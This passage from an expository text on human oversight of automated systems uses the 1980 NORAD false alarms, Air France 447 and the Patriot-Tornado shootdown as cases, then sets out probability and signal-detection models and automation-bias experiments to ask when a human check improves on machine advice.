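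Officials disagreed about how dangerous this had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data at every step. A declassified document in the National Security Archive at George Washington University also records that "nothing irreversible was done". But Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to another document in the archive, and GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two views are compatible, since the human check worked but was needed twice in four days.

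Hart and Goldwater also noticed an air of confusion after the staff had decided that the data were false. They wondered whether the same staff would have recognised a real attack if it had begun just after a burst of false data. The events of June 1980 do not show whether they would have.

NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like a warning, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. It changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the data from the sensors.

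### Air France flight 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Shortly after 2:10 a.m. the autopilot disconnected. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, and everyone on board died.

The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority, BEA, reconstructs the flight. The aircraft measured its speed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked all three, and their speed readings dropped within about four seconds of one another. The speed on the left-hand display went from about 275 knots to 60. Having three probes gave little protection because the same ice affected them all.

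The computers detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust, and switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. But they did not display a message saying that the speeds disagreed. The messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the protections. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought could make a crew believe that the main danger was flying too fast.

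The pilots also had a flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show where to point the aircraft. It is a command display, which shows what to do but not why. The bars disappeared when the measured speeds became too inconsistent and returned automatically when two speeds agreed again. Two blocked probes can agree on a speed that is far too low, so the return of the bars did not guarantee that the data were correct.

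The bars had been set to hold the cruising altitude, but at one point they came back with a target of climbing at 6,000 feet per minute, about as fast as the aircraft was already climbing. A small label showed the new target, and neither pilot read it out. The table covers the first minute and a half.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Target of the flight director | What was happening |
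|---|---|---|
| **3–12** | None, bars absent | The pilot flying pulls the nose up, and a stall warning sounds briefly twice |
| **12–16** | Return to the cruising altitude | The pilots have just noticed that the speeds are wrong |
| **21–31** | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute | The other pilot notices the climb and asks for a descent |
| **31–42** | None, bars absent except for one second | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
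| **42–95** | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute | A continuous stall warning starts at 46 seconds, and the nose rises to 16 degrees |

The BEA concluded that the pilot flying "likely" tried to follow the flight director's horizontal bar after the continuous stall warning began. He kept the nose close to the bar and on average slightly above it. The flight recorder did not store the bar's position, so the investigators had to recalculate it, and for some seconds they could only set limits on it. The BEA also thought that a nose-up order may have made the stall warning less believable, since the correct response to a stall is to lower the nose. The headline of AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) is much more definite than the BEA's conclusion.

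The bars don't explain how the climb began, because they were absent for most of the first few seconds, when the pilot pulled the nose up to 11 degrees. The BEA suggested that he was startled and may have been trying to regain altitude the aircraft had not lost. The blocked probes had made the altitude on his display drop by about 330 feet. Before the autopilot disconnected, he had also wanted to climb out of the clouds. So the flight director probably helped to keep the nose up, but the aircraft was already climbing steeply.

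The pilots had evidence that did not depend on the probes. Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the flight director and automatic controls, then set a known nose angle and engine thrust. An aircraft with the right angle and thrust will fly at a safe speed, whatever the speed display shows. One of the copilots announced "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but neither copilot called for the procedure. The copilot who was not flying noticed the climb by comparing instruments. His colleague agreed to descend and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

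The copilot tried to get a better speed reading by switching the right-hand display to the third source of airspeed. That source was still wrong, and the one he switched away from was about to recover, so his colleague saw a false speed for longer. Switching sources is a sensible check only if the pilot knows which source to trust.

The stall warning was the clearest evidence that the aircraft was in danger. It used separate sensors that measured the angle at which the air met the wings, and it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. But the computers discarded the angle readings whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so later in the fall the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the angle readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back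 up, and the warning stopped.

Only 46 seconds passed between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the continuous stall warning. The pilots could have had longer if they had not moved the controls. When investigators simulated the same period without any pilot input, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its nose angle and altitude hardly changed.

The BEA gave many other causes. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, and their simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed was set just after take-off, with none of the messages that filled the screen on flight 447. They had little experience of stall warnings. The captain had left without clearly telling both of them who was in charge, and after the failure surprised them, they stopped coordinating their work.

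Earlier flights support this wider explanation. The BEA studied 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed while cruising. It found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure, and the flight director bars also reappeared on those flights, yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe range of speed and angle. Missing the procedure and seeing the bars reappear were therefore common and usually harmless. Flight 447 differed in its steep climb and in the pilots' failure to recognise the stall that followed.

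### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an RAF Tornado was returning from a mission to its base in Kuwait. It had just started to descend when a missile from a US Army Patriot battery hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

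The Patriot's radar had detected a real object, and the board found no fault in how it tracked the aircraft. But the Patriot received no reply from the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which military aircraft carry to answer signals from friendly forces automatically. The board concluded that the IFF had failed, most likely because it had lost power, and that nothing in the cockpit showed the failure. The ground crew had tested the system before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches.

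The Patriot's computer classified objects by how they flew and other features, including whether they answered the IFF signal. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

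The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. They checked its IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no response. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The IFF check gave them almost no new information, because the computer had already used the lack of a reply as evidence that the object was a missile. The same silence then seemed to confirm the classification it had helped produce. It was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer, silence does little to distinguish them from missiles.

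The battery could also have used an unencrypted form of IFF, which all the coalition aircraft had, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board of inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. The unencrypted form might not have saved the Tornado, however, because a power failure could have disabled both forms at once.

Other units had a wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

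Waiting would probably have helped too, because the Tornado's path would have changed as it descended and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time on how to identify false alarms.

That training suited a war with many incoming missiles. In Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. Those numbers roughly imply prior odds of 4,600 to 1 in favour of a friendly aircraft. By Bayes' rule, the observed features would have to be about 4,600 times as likely in a missile as in a friendly aircraft to make the chances even. Criteria broad enough to include an ordinary descent, plus a missing reply from an unreliable system, are unlikely to have come close to that ratio.

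The crew could not have done this calculation in a minute, and they had reason to fear that waiting would kill them if the missile was real. Their commanders and the system's designers had more time. The UK defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The board's list of contributory factors also included the route planners had given the aircraft and misleading instructions about flying without IFF. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over what the system did, which would require new software, displays and training.

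### Why the check worked only in 1980

In each case, some evidence did not depend on the part that had failed. The people in charge differed in whether they could get that evidence and whether they knew how to interpret it.

| | Missile warnings | Flight 447 | Tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unaffected evidence** | Data straight from the sensors | Nose angle and engine thrust | Other units' picture of the airspace |
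| **Access to it** | On a separate display | On the instrument panel | Poor, because equipment was missing |
| **Time available** | Minutes | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning | About one minute |
| **First action** | Start the bombers' engines | Pull the nose up | Fire a missile |

If the sensors showed no missiles, the officers at Strategic Air Command could tell that the numbers from NORAD were wrong without knowing whether the cause was a chip, a program or a loose wire. The pilots of flight 447 had a much harder task, because they had to connect messages and alarms with a procedure they had practised only in different circumstances, while flying the aircraft by hand. The Patriot crew had no access to most of the evidence, and the check they could make used information that the computer had already taken into account.

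Experience with false alarms probably mattered as well. From January 1979 to June 1980, staff in the missile warning system held 147 conferences, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. None was an attack. They also held 3,703 routine conferences about other events. People who deal with false warnings every week know what one looks like and have a procedure for handling it. The Patriot crew and the copilots had much less practice with the kind of error they faced.

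Strategic Air Command could also take a useful first step that was reversible. Starting the engines protected the bombers if the warning was real and did little harm if it was false, so the officers could start them while still checking the warning. A Patriot crew cannot undo a launch. The pilot of flight 447 could have undone his first action by lowering the nose, but he had to recognise the mistake within about a minute.

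These explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from three cases which difference mattered most. The officers in 1980 had better data, more time, more practice and an easier first step. With only one minute and no direct sensor display, they might have done no better than the Patriot crew.

### How often such failures happen

The three cases are even less useful for estimating how often supervisors accept bad data. They are well documented because they led to deaths or a nuclear alert, but there is usually no inquiry when an operator notices a faulty reading and carries on. The cases also can't show how common under-reliance is, because they include at most one example of it. The copilots of flight 447 did not lower the nose in response to a correct stall warning, and the BEA thought they might have doubted the warning or failed to recognise it.

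Even the organisations involved had incomplete records. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data caused by equipment faults, and its spokesmen could only estimate that this happened two or three times a year. Air France had nine crew reports of unreliable airspeed on its A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009. When it searched its recorded flight data after the accident, it found six more incidents with no such report.

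The error rate also depends on what one counts. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. They fired at friendly aircraft in two incidents, so if there were two million observations, the error rate was one in a million. But the batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, so two of these 11 engagements were mistakes. The second rate is closer to what a crew needs to know when deciding whether to fire at a target the system shows, though 11 engagements are too few to make it reliable.

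## When a human check improves on the machine's advice

The officers at Strategic Air Command did better than the computer in 1980 by rejecting its advice. But a supervisor who can reject wrong advice can also reject right advice. Whether the check helps overall depends on how often each happens and on what the supervisor does next. A short probability calculation by Lehner and colleagues gives a result less favourable to human checking than one might expect.

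### Accepting half the advice

Lehner and colleagues imagine a decision aid that is right 70 percent of the time and a person who is right 60 percent of the time working alone. Because the aid makes mistakes, the person considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, but is no more likely to accept a right one than a wrong one. After rejecting a recommendation, the person has less time to decide and finds the right answer only 40 percent of the time.

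Over 1,000 problems, the person accepts 500 recommendations, of which 350 are right, and correctly solves 200 of the other 500 problems. The total is 550 right answers, or 55 percent, which is worse than either the aid or the person would have done alone.

The person would do better by accepting more of the advice. If they accepted 90 percent of it at random, they would be right 67 percent of the time. When someone can't tell right advice from wrong, their accuracy is a weighted average of the aid's 70 percent and their own 40 percent after a rejection, so it can't exceed 70 percent.

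Assuming by default that a person can't tell good advice from bad seems too strong. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it, and an operator standing next to a leaking pipe has evidence that the computer lacks. Lehner and colleagues defend this default by arguing that, without it, we would be claiming that the less accurate problem solver can outperform the more accurate one before even working on the problem.

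If the person's errors are independent of the aid's, at least one of them will be right on 88 percent of problems, so someone who always knew which to believe would far outperform either alone.

### The condition for a useful check

How much discrimination is enough? The calculation needs five quantities:

- *a* is the share of the advice that is right.
- *h* is the chance that the person accepts right advice.
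- *f* is the chance that the person accepts wrong advice.
- *r* is the chance that the person ends up correct after rejecting right advice, perhaps by working through the problem and reaching the same answer.
- *w* is the chance that the person ends up correct after rejecting wrong advice.

The accuracy of the person and the aid together is then

ah + a(1 − h)r + (1 − a)(1 − f)w.

The three terms cover right advice that the person accepts, right advice that the person rejects but then rediscovers, and wrong advice that the person replaces with a right answer.

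Accepting everything gives an accuracy of a. The check does better if the sum above is greater than a, and moving the first two terms to the other side gives

(1 − a)(1 − f)w > a(1 − h)(1 − r).

In words, the person must turn wrong advice into right answers more often than they turn right advice into wrong answers. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)(1 − h)w puts the person's discrimination on one side:

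(1 − f) / (1 − h) > a / (1 − a) × (1 − r) / w.

The left side is the person's probability of rejecting wrong advice divided by their probability of rejecting right advice. In the example, the right side is 0.7/0.3 × 0.6/0.4 = 3.5, so the person has to be more than 3.5 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice.

Lehner and colleagues then consider a moderately discriminating person who accepts 70 percent of right advice and 30 percent of wrong advice, and so is only 2.3 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. This person's accuracy is 0.490 + 0.084 + 0.084 = 0.658, which they report as 0.66 in one place and 0.68 in another. They treat this as a success because it beats the 60 percent that the person achieves unaided, but accepting all the advice would have been more accurate. Someone who accepted 90 percent of right advice and 10 percent of wrong advice would reach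 76.6 percent.

Much of the difficulty comes from the time that checking takes. If checking took no time, the person would still be right 60 percent of the time after rejecting the advice, and the required ratio would fall from 3.5 to 1.6. The moderately discriminating person would then be right 74.2 percent of the time, more often than the aid.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of this condition that makes no assumption about how the person decides. If the machine is more accurate than the person, and the person never abandons an answer they both gave, then the final decisions are more accurate than either one's alone exactly when justified overrides outnumber unjustified ones. If the person sometimes abandons a shared answer, those cases count too.

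They applied this to seven sets of data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI system, and then decided. In three of the seven, the final diagnoses beat both the clinicians' initial diagnoses and the AI's advice. One of the other four came from a study of knee scans, in which radiologists replaced a wrong AI answer with a right one 203 times and a right answer with a wrong one 249 times. Their final accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 80 percent for the AI.

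In the four unsuccessful data sets from Campagner and colleagues, clinicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 86 percent of the time, but those who had been wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. These counts point more towards clinicians failing to accept correct advice than towards the paper's suggestion that a very accurate machine can discourage people from correcting it. The AI was also more accurate than the clinicians in all four data sets, and slightly or clearly less accurate in the other three. A more accurate machine makes the condition harder to meet even if people behave in the same way.

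### What happens as the machine improves

Suppose a supervisor always catches half of the wrong advice, and is right 40 percent of the time after any rejection. Rejecting a wrong recommendation then adds 0.4 right answers on average, and rejecting a right one loses 0.6. For every 1,000 recommendations, the table shows how many right ones the supervisor can reject before the check does more harm than good.

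| Share of advice that is right | Wrong advice caught | Errors corrected | Right advice the supervisor can afford to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 150 of 300 | 60 | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| **95%** | 25 of 50 | 10 | 17 of 950 (1.8%) |
| **99%** | 5 of 10 | 2 | 3 of 990 (0.34%) |

The supervisor is just as good at catching errors in the last row as in the first, but there are far fewer errors to catch and many more correct recommendations to reject by mistake.

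von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the example of a mammogram that detects 80 percent of breast cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women. A supervisor with the same abilities, checking advice that is wrong 1 percent of the time, would be mistaken in about 93 percent of rejections, for the same reason that most of the tank's alarms were false.

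The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, too. Range checks, for example, mainly remove absurd readings that an operator would have noticed anyway. So f may rise as the machine improves, and the supervisor would then catch less than half of the wrong advice.

People can be much worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones than these calculations require. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the AI had low confidence, people adopted 77 percent of its right suggestions and 61 percent of its wrong ones. They were 1.7 times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one. With r and w at 0.4, such a check would improve on automatic acceptance only if fewer than 53 percent of the suggestions were right.

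### When the person and the machine share a sensor

Suppose the operator of the storage tank rejects the advice to shut it down and works out the temperature from the same biased sensor. The operator gets the same false 101 °C as the computer and also concludes that the tank needs to be shut down. For errors that come from a shared sensor, w is close to zero.

If w is zero, the left side of (1 − a)(1 − f)w > a(1 − h)(1 − r) is also zero, and the check can't improve on automatic acceptance, however suspicious the operator is. It does harm whenever the operator rejects right advice and fails to rediscover it. In practice the operator would probably accept the wrong advice, because it matches the gauge reading.

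Many systems will fall in between. Suppose that after rejecting wrong advice, the operator is never right when the error came from a shared sensor, and is right 40 percent of the time otherwise. If half of the wrong advice they reject comes from shared sensor errors, w averages 0.2. With an aid that is right 70 percent of the time, the operator now has to be 7 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, instead of 3.5 times.

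Lehner and colleagues also consider shared errors, but their comparison makes the harm look too small. They assume that the aid is right whenever the person would be, and that the person is right on 60 percent of all problems. This gives r = 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and w = 0. The moderately discriminating person is then right 67 percent of the time. They compare this with their figure of 68 percent for independent errors and conclude that shared errors have a small effect.

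But that figure, which should be 0.658, is for a person who is right only 40 percent of the time after rejecting the aid's advice. At the same 60 percent skill, accuracy is 74.2 percent when errors are independent. Sharing errors with the aid therefore lowers accuracy by about seven percentage points, not one, to below the aid's own 70 percent.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It treats the benefit of AI advice as the value of the information the advice adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. The more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of conditions in which the two together can outperform either alone. The penalty can also grow if people treat the advice as independent of their own evidence when both come from the same source. The Patriot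 crew were in this position when they checked for an IFF reply that the computer had already looked for.

### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Two supervisors can be equally good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and still accept different amounts of it. Signal detection theory separates this ability from the tendency to accept advice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to AI oversight, where the "signal" a person has to detect is an inaccurate or unfair output.

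Suppose each recommendation makes the supervisor suspicious to some degree, and wrong advice raises more suspicion on average. The supervisor rejects a recommendation if suspicion is above a cut-off called the criterion. In the usual version of the theory, suspicion is normally distributed for both right and wrong advice, with the same standard deviation. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the supervisor tells wrong advice from right.

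*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives formulas for checking AI-assisted work in this way. In the notation used here, they are

d′ = z(1 − f) − z(1 − h)

c = −½ [z(1 − f) + z(1 − h)],

where c is the criterion and z turns a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the moderately discriminating person, z(0.7) = 0.52 and z(0.3) = −0.52, so d′ is 1.05 and c is 0.

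A person with a higher c rejects advice only when they are more suspicious of it. The table shows the effect of changing this person's c while d′ stays the same. The aid is right 70 percent of the time, and the person is right 40 percent of the time after rejecting its advice.

| Criterion | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 94% | 68% | 53% |
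| **0** | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| **1.2** | 25% | 4% | 71% |
| **Accept everything** | 0% | 0% | 70% |

So the person in Lehner and colleagues' example could discriminate just well enough to beat the aid, but was too ready to reject its advice. The best criterion is to reject advice only when the person's level of suspicion is at least 3.5 times as likely with wrong advice as with right advice, the same ratio as before. If the aid were right 99 percent of the time, the required ratio would be about 149. A person with a d′ of 1.05 should then reject only about one wrong recommendation in 90,000, which in practice means accepting all of the aid's advice.

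Measuring d′ requires a test with many errors in the machine's advice. A supervisor who catches all three errors in a short test has a rejection rate of 100 percent for wrong advice, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends combining results from several tests, and adding a half to the number of errors caught and one to the total number of errors, which in this case gives a rate of 3.5/4, or 88 percent.

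In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Compared with having no AI, the recommendations lowered people's criterion for saying that the theme was present by 0.19 to 0.34, but had no significant effect on d′ or accuracy. People were accepting weaker evidence, which a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed. However, each person made only 20 judgements, so small changes in d′ could have gone unnoticed.

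The same theory can describe how well people judge themselves. Sheridan suggested asking people to predict whether they would succeed at a task, then comparing how often they predicted success when they did succeed and when they failed. Someone who always predicts success is confident but can't tell when they will fail. Lehner and colleagues show that the ability to predict one's own success can replace the ability to judge advice. Suppose a person is right 60 percent of the time and correctly predicts their own success or failure 70 percent of the time. If they rely on themselves when they expect to succeed and otherwise accept the aid's advice, they will be right 74.2 percent of the time, provided that their errors are independent of the aid's and the prediction takes no time.

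### How much a perfect combination could gain

In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated the most a person can gain from an aid that only indicates whether something is wrong. They assumed that the person and the aid have independent information and that the person gives the aid exactly the weight it deserves. d′ measures how well the person or the aid distinguishes a fault from normal operation.

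If the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, the best combination of their judgments has a d′ of about 1.3. When faults are as common as normal operation, that raises accuracy from 69 to 74 percent. But if the aid's d′ is 2 and the person's is still 1, the combined d′ is only 2.06, and accuracy rises from 84.1 percent for the aid alone to 84.8 percent, even though the person uses the aid perfectly.

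Using the aid perfectly means having a different cut-off for each of its outputs. After an alert, the person should need less evidence of their own to conclude there is a fault, and without an alert they should need more. In the last example, a person who moves the cut-offs only half as far as they should would be right about 82 percent of the time, which is worse than the aid alone. Meyer and Kuchar cite several experiments in which people gave too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones.

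### Why probabilities are not enough

Telling each other how sure they are is not enough to guarantee that a person and a computer will decide better together. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning their probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will, in some situations, do worse than whichever of them is less accurate, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one. This is true even if both are calibrated, meaning, for example, that faults occur in 80 percent of the cases to which they give an 80 percent chance.

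An example shows how this can happen. At each of two plants, an operator and a computer each estimate the chance of a fault in every case as either 80 or 40 percent. The table shows the results for 100 cases.

| Operator's estimate | Computer's estimate | Cases | Real faults at plant A | Real faults at plant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| **80%** | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
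| **40%** | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **40%** | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The operator and the computer are calibrated at both plants, and each is right 70 percent of the time. One natural rule is to average their estimates and report a fault if the average is above 50 percent. When they disagree, the average is 60 percent, so this rule reports a fault. It is right in 80 cases at plant B and 60 at plant A. A rule that reports a fault only when both estimates are 80 percent is right in 60 cases at plant B and 80 at plant A.

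The estimates look the same at both plants, so they don't show which rule to use. Someone has to find out what happened in past disagreements, or have good reason to think the errors are independent.

Peng and colleagues' theorem allows one exception. Following a calibrated person who is completely certain is always safe. For example, an operator who can see that the tank is empty can reject a warning that its contents are overheating. This supports letting the computer normally decide and having the person correct only obvious mistakes. Being 95 percent sure isn't enough, because a person who is right in 95 percent of the cases where they feel that sure may be right much less often in those where the computer disagrees.

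Independence can also come from a second person. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) considers a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and another person breaks the tie if they disagree. If all three are right 70 percent of the time and make independent errors, the procedure is right 78.4 percent of the time. But if the people are right only 60 percent of the time, that falls to 69.6 percent, slightly less than the AI alone. The paper finds that when the AI is more accurate, a person who readily accepts its advice can do better than this procedure, even with poor discrimination.

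### Costs, graded answers and learning

All these calculations count right and wrong answers, but some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose that following wrong advice costs M and wrongly departing from right advice costs N. The person should then be more than

a / (1 − a) × (1 − r) / w × N / M

times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. With r and w at 0.4 and advice that is right 99 percent of the time, this is about 149 if the costs are equal. If following wrong advice is 100 times as costly, it falls to about 1.5, and even the moderately discriminating person does more good than harm. A supervisor who lowers the overall accuracy of a very reliable system can therefore still be worth having, if the few errors they catch are disastrous ones.

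The harm each mistake would do can also weaken the case for a human check. When the computer recommends shutting down reactor 3, wrongly rejecting the advice is deadlier than wrongly accepting it, so the operator should reject it only on very strong evidence. If the computer advised keeping the reactor running, a fairly weak suspicion could justify a shutdown.

Answers can also be partly right. Lehner and colleagues say that their analysis would change little if some solutions were merely better than others. That is reasonable if the person has to choose between the computer's answer and their own, but with numbers they can also combine the two. If an operator and a computer each estimate a temperature with an independent random error of 4 degrees, the average of their estimates has an error of 4/√2 = 2.8 degrees. The operator improves the estimate without ever detecting a mistake. (Averaging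 would be a bad way to settle the difference between 180 and 230 °C at reactor 3, where one of the figures may come from a broken sensor.)

Finally, the model treats each recommendation as a separate event, but a biased sensor affects every recommendation until someone repairs it. An operator who notices the bias once and reports it could prevent hundreds of later errors. Checking also builds the record of past disagreements that the operators at plants A and B would need, if someone later finds out who was right. A supervisor who accepts everything may be more accurate in the short term but has less chance to learn which situations make the computer fail.

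## What people do when the advice is wrong

Whether a human check is useful depends on how often people accept wrong advice, which only experiments can measure. Researchers give people a task with a machine's help, plant an error in the advice or wait for the machine to make one, and count how many people follow it. In two experiments with the same simulated life-support system, 21 percent and 75 percent of people followed the wrong advice. In a recent trivia tournament, experienced players gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one less than 2 percent of the time.

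### Early experiments in simulated flight

In 1996, Mosier and Skitka described automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested for it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the ordinary gauges were always right. Participants with only the gauges did better at monitoring than those who also had the computer.

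People with the computer made two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, they missed an event because the computer had not pointed it out. In a commission error, they followed the computer's recommendation although the gauges and their own training contradicted it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, still uses this division. At the chemical plant, an operator who shuts down a healthy reactor because of a false message makes a commission error.

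Skitka and colleagues suggested that people who make commission errors might not look for other information, or might find it and discount it. The error alone doesn't show whether a person checked the gauges, so an experimenter needs a record of what each person looked at.

### What people had checked

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor failed. The student then had to find the cause and order a repair. The screen hid most of the readings, and a click revealed one for ten seconds, so the log recorded which readings each student had opened.

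Fourteen students worked without an aid. The other 42 had an aid that named the fault. The experimenters warned them that it could be wrong and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students (43 percent) followed. Thirteen of the 14 students without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis could probably have done so too.

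Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped readings they needed. The other 11 had opened every reading required to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but still ordered the wrong repair. The 18 spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Students who caught the mistake spent longer, as one would expect if a number had surprised them.

These times suggest that many students looked at the readings without taking them in. But some may have noticed the conflict and quickly decided to trust the aid. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis.

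| What the student did | Students | The same mistake at reactor 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not open all the necessary readings** | 6 | The operator never looks at the gauge |
| **Opened them all but could not report them correctly** | 4 | The operator looks at the gauge but doesn't register that it shows 180 °C |
| **Reported the conflict but still followed the aid** | 1 | The operator notices the 180 °C and shuts the reactor down anyway |

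Three of the four students who misreported the readings remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. A normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

Eleven errors are too few to say how common each mechanism is. A memory test also can't fully distinguish a student who never noticed the low flow from one who noticed it and later misremembered it. Still, both experiments suggest inattention caused more errors than a deliberate decision to trust the machine over the evidence.

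The way to prevent the error depends on why the operator makes it. A rule that operators must open the gauge before accepting advice might help those who don't look. It would do little for those who look without taking in the number, though a log of their clicks would show a complete check. An operator who sees the conflict and still defers to the computer needs something else, such as a reason to think the gauge is more reliable. Deferring isn't always a mistake, since a gauge can break too, but in this simulation the readings clearly contradicted the aid.

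The aid helped more overall than its one wrong diagnosis suggests. Students with the aid correctly diagnosed nearly all of the other 18 faults, compared with 91 percent for students without it. Over all 19 faults, accuracy was about 98 percent with the aid and 91 percent without. The aid raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 36 when it was wrong. If people kept following wrong diagnoses at the same rate, the aid would stop being useful once about one diagnosis in five was wrong.

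### The effort and time that checking takes

The easiest faults to check in the simulation required two readings. The hardest also required two adjustments to the system, because the readings alone were consistent with two different faults. While the aid was right, students completed 97.6 percent of the necessary checks for the easiest faults, 93.1 percent for those of medium difficulty and 91.1 percent for the hardest.

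One of the aid's three versions carried out the repair itself once the student approved the diagnosis. Students with this version were the most likely to skip the extra adjustments. They also ordered the correct repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the versions that left more of the work to them. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the versions, but each version had only 14 users.

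Approving quickly benefited these students because the repair began sooner. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), which Manzey and colleagues describe, the most automated aid acted after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed the action, so approving early saved no time. People with that aid spent more time checking than people with a less automated one. The groups also differed in time pressure and practice, so the veto may not explain the extra checking. But it is plausible that people check more when they gain nothing by skipping the check.

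Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise found that time pressure and heavy workloads increase reliance on automation. People are also more likely to trust a machine too much when its output is hard to verify. The operator at reactor 3 faces all of these conditions, with two minutes to respond, an alarm, and a core temperature that no gauge on the console can confirm.

People can also approve too much when no machine is advising them. In the United States, a court can give a creditor a default judgment if the person sued for a debt doesn't respond, but court staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes for each case. Research assistants who applied detailed guidelines needed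 14 minutes. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

### Advice from current AI systems

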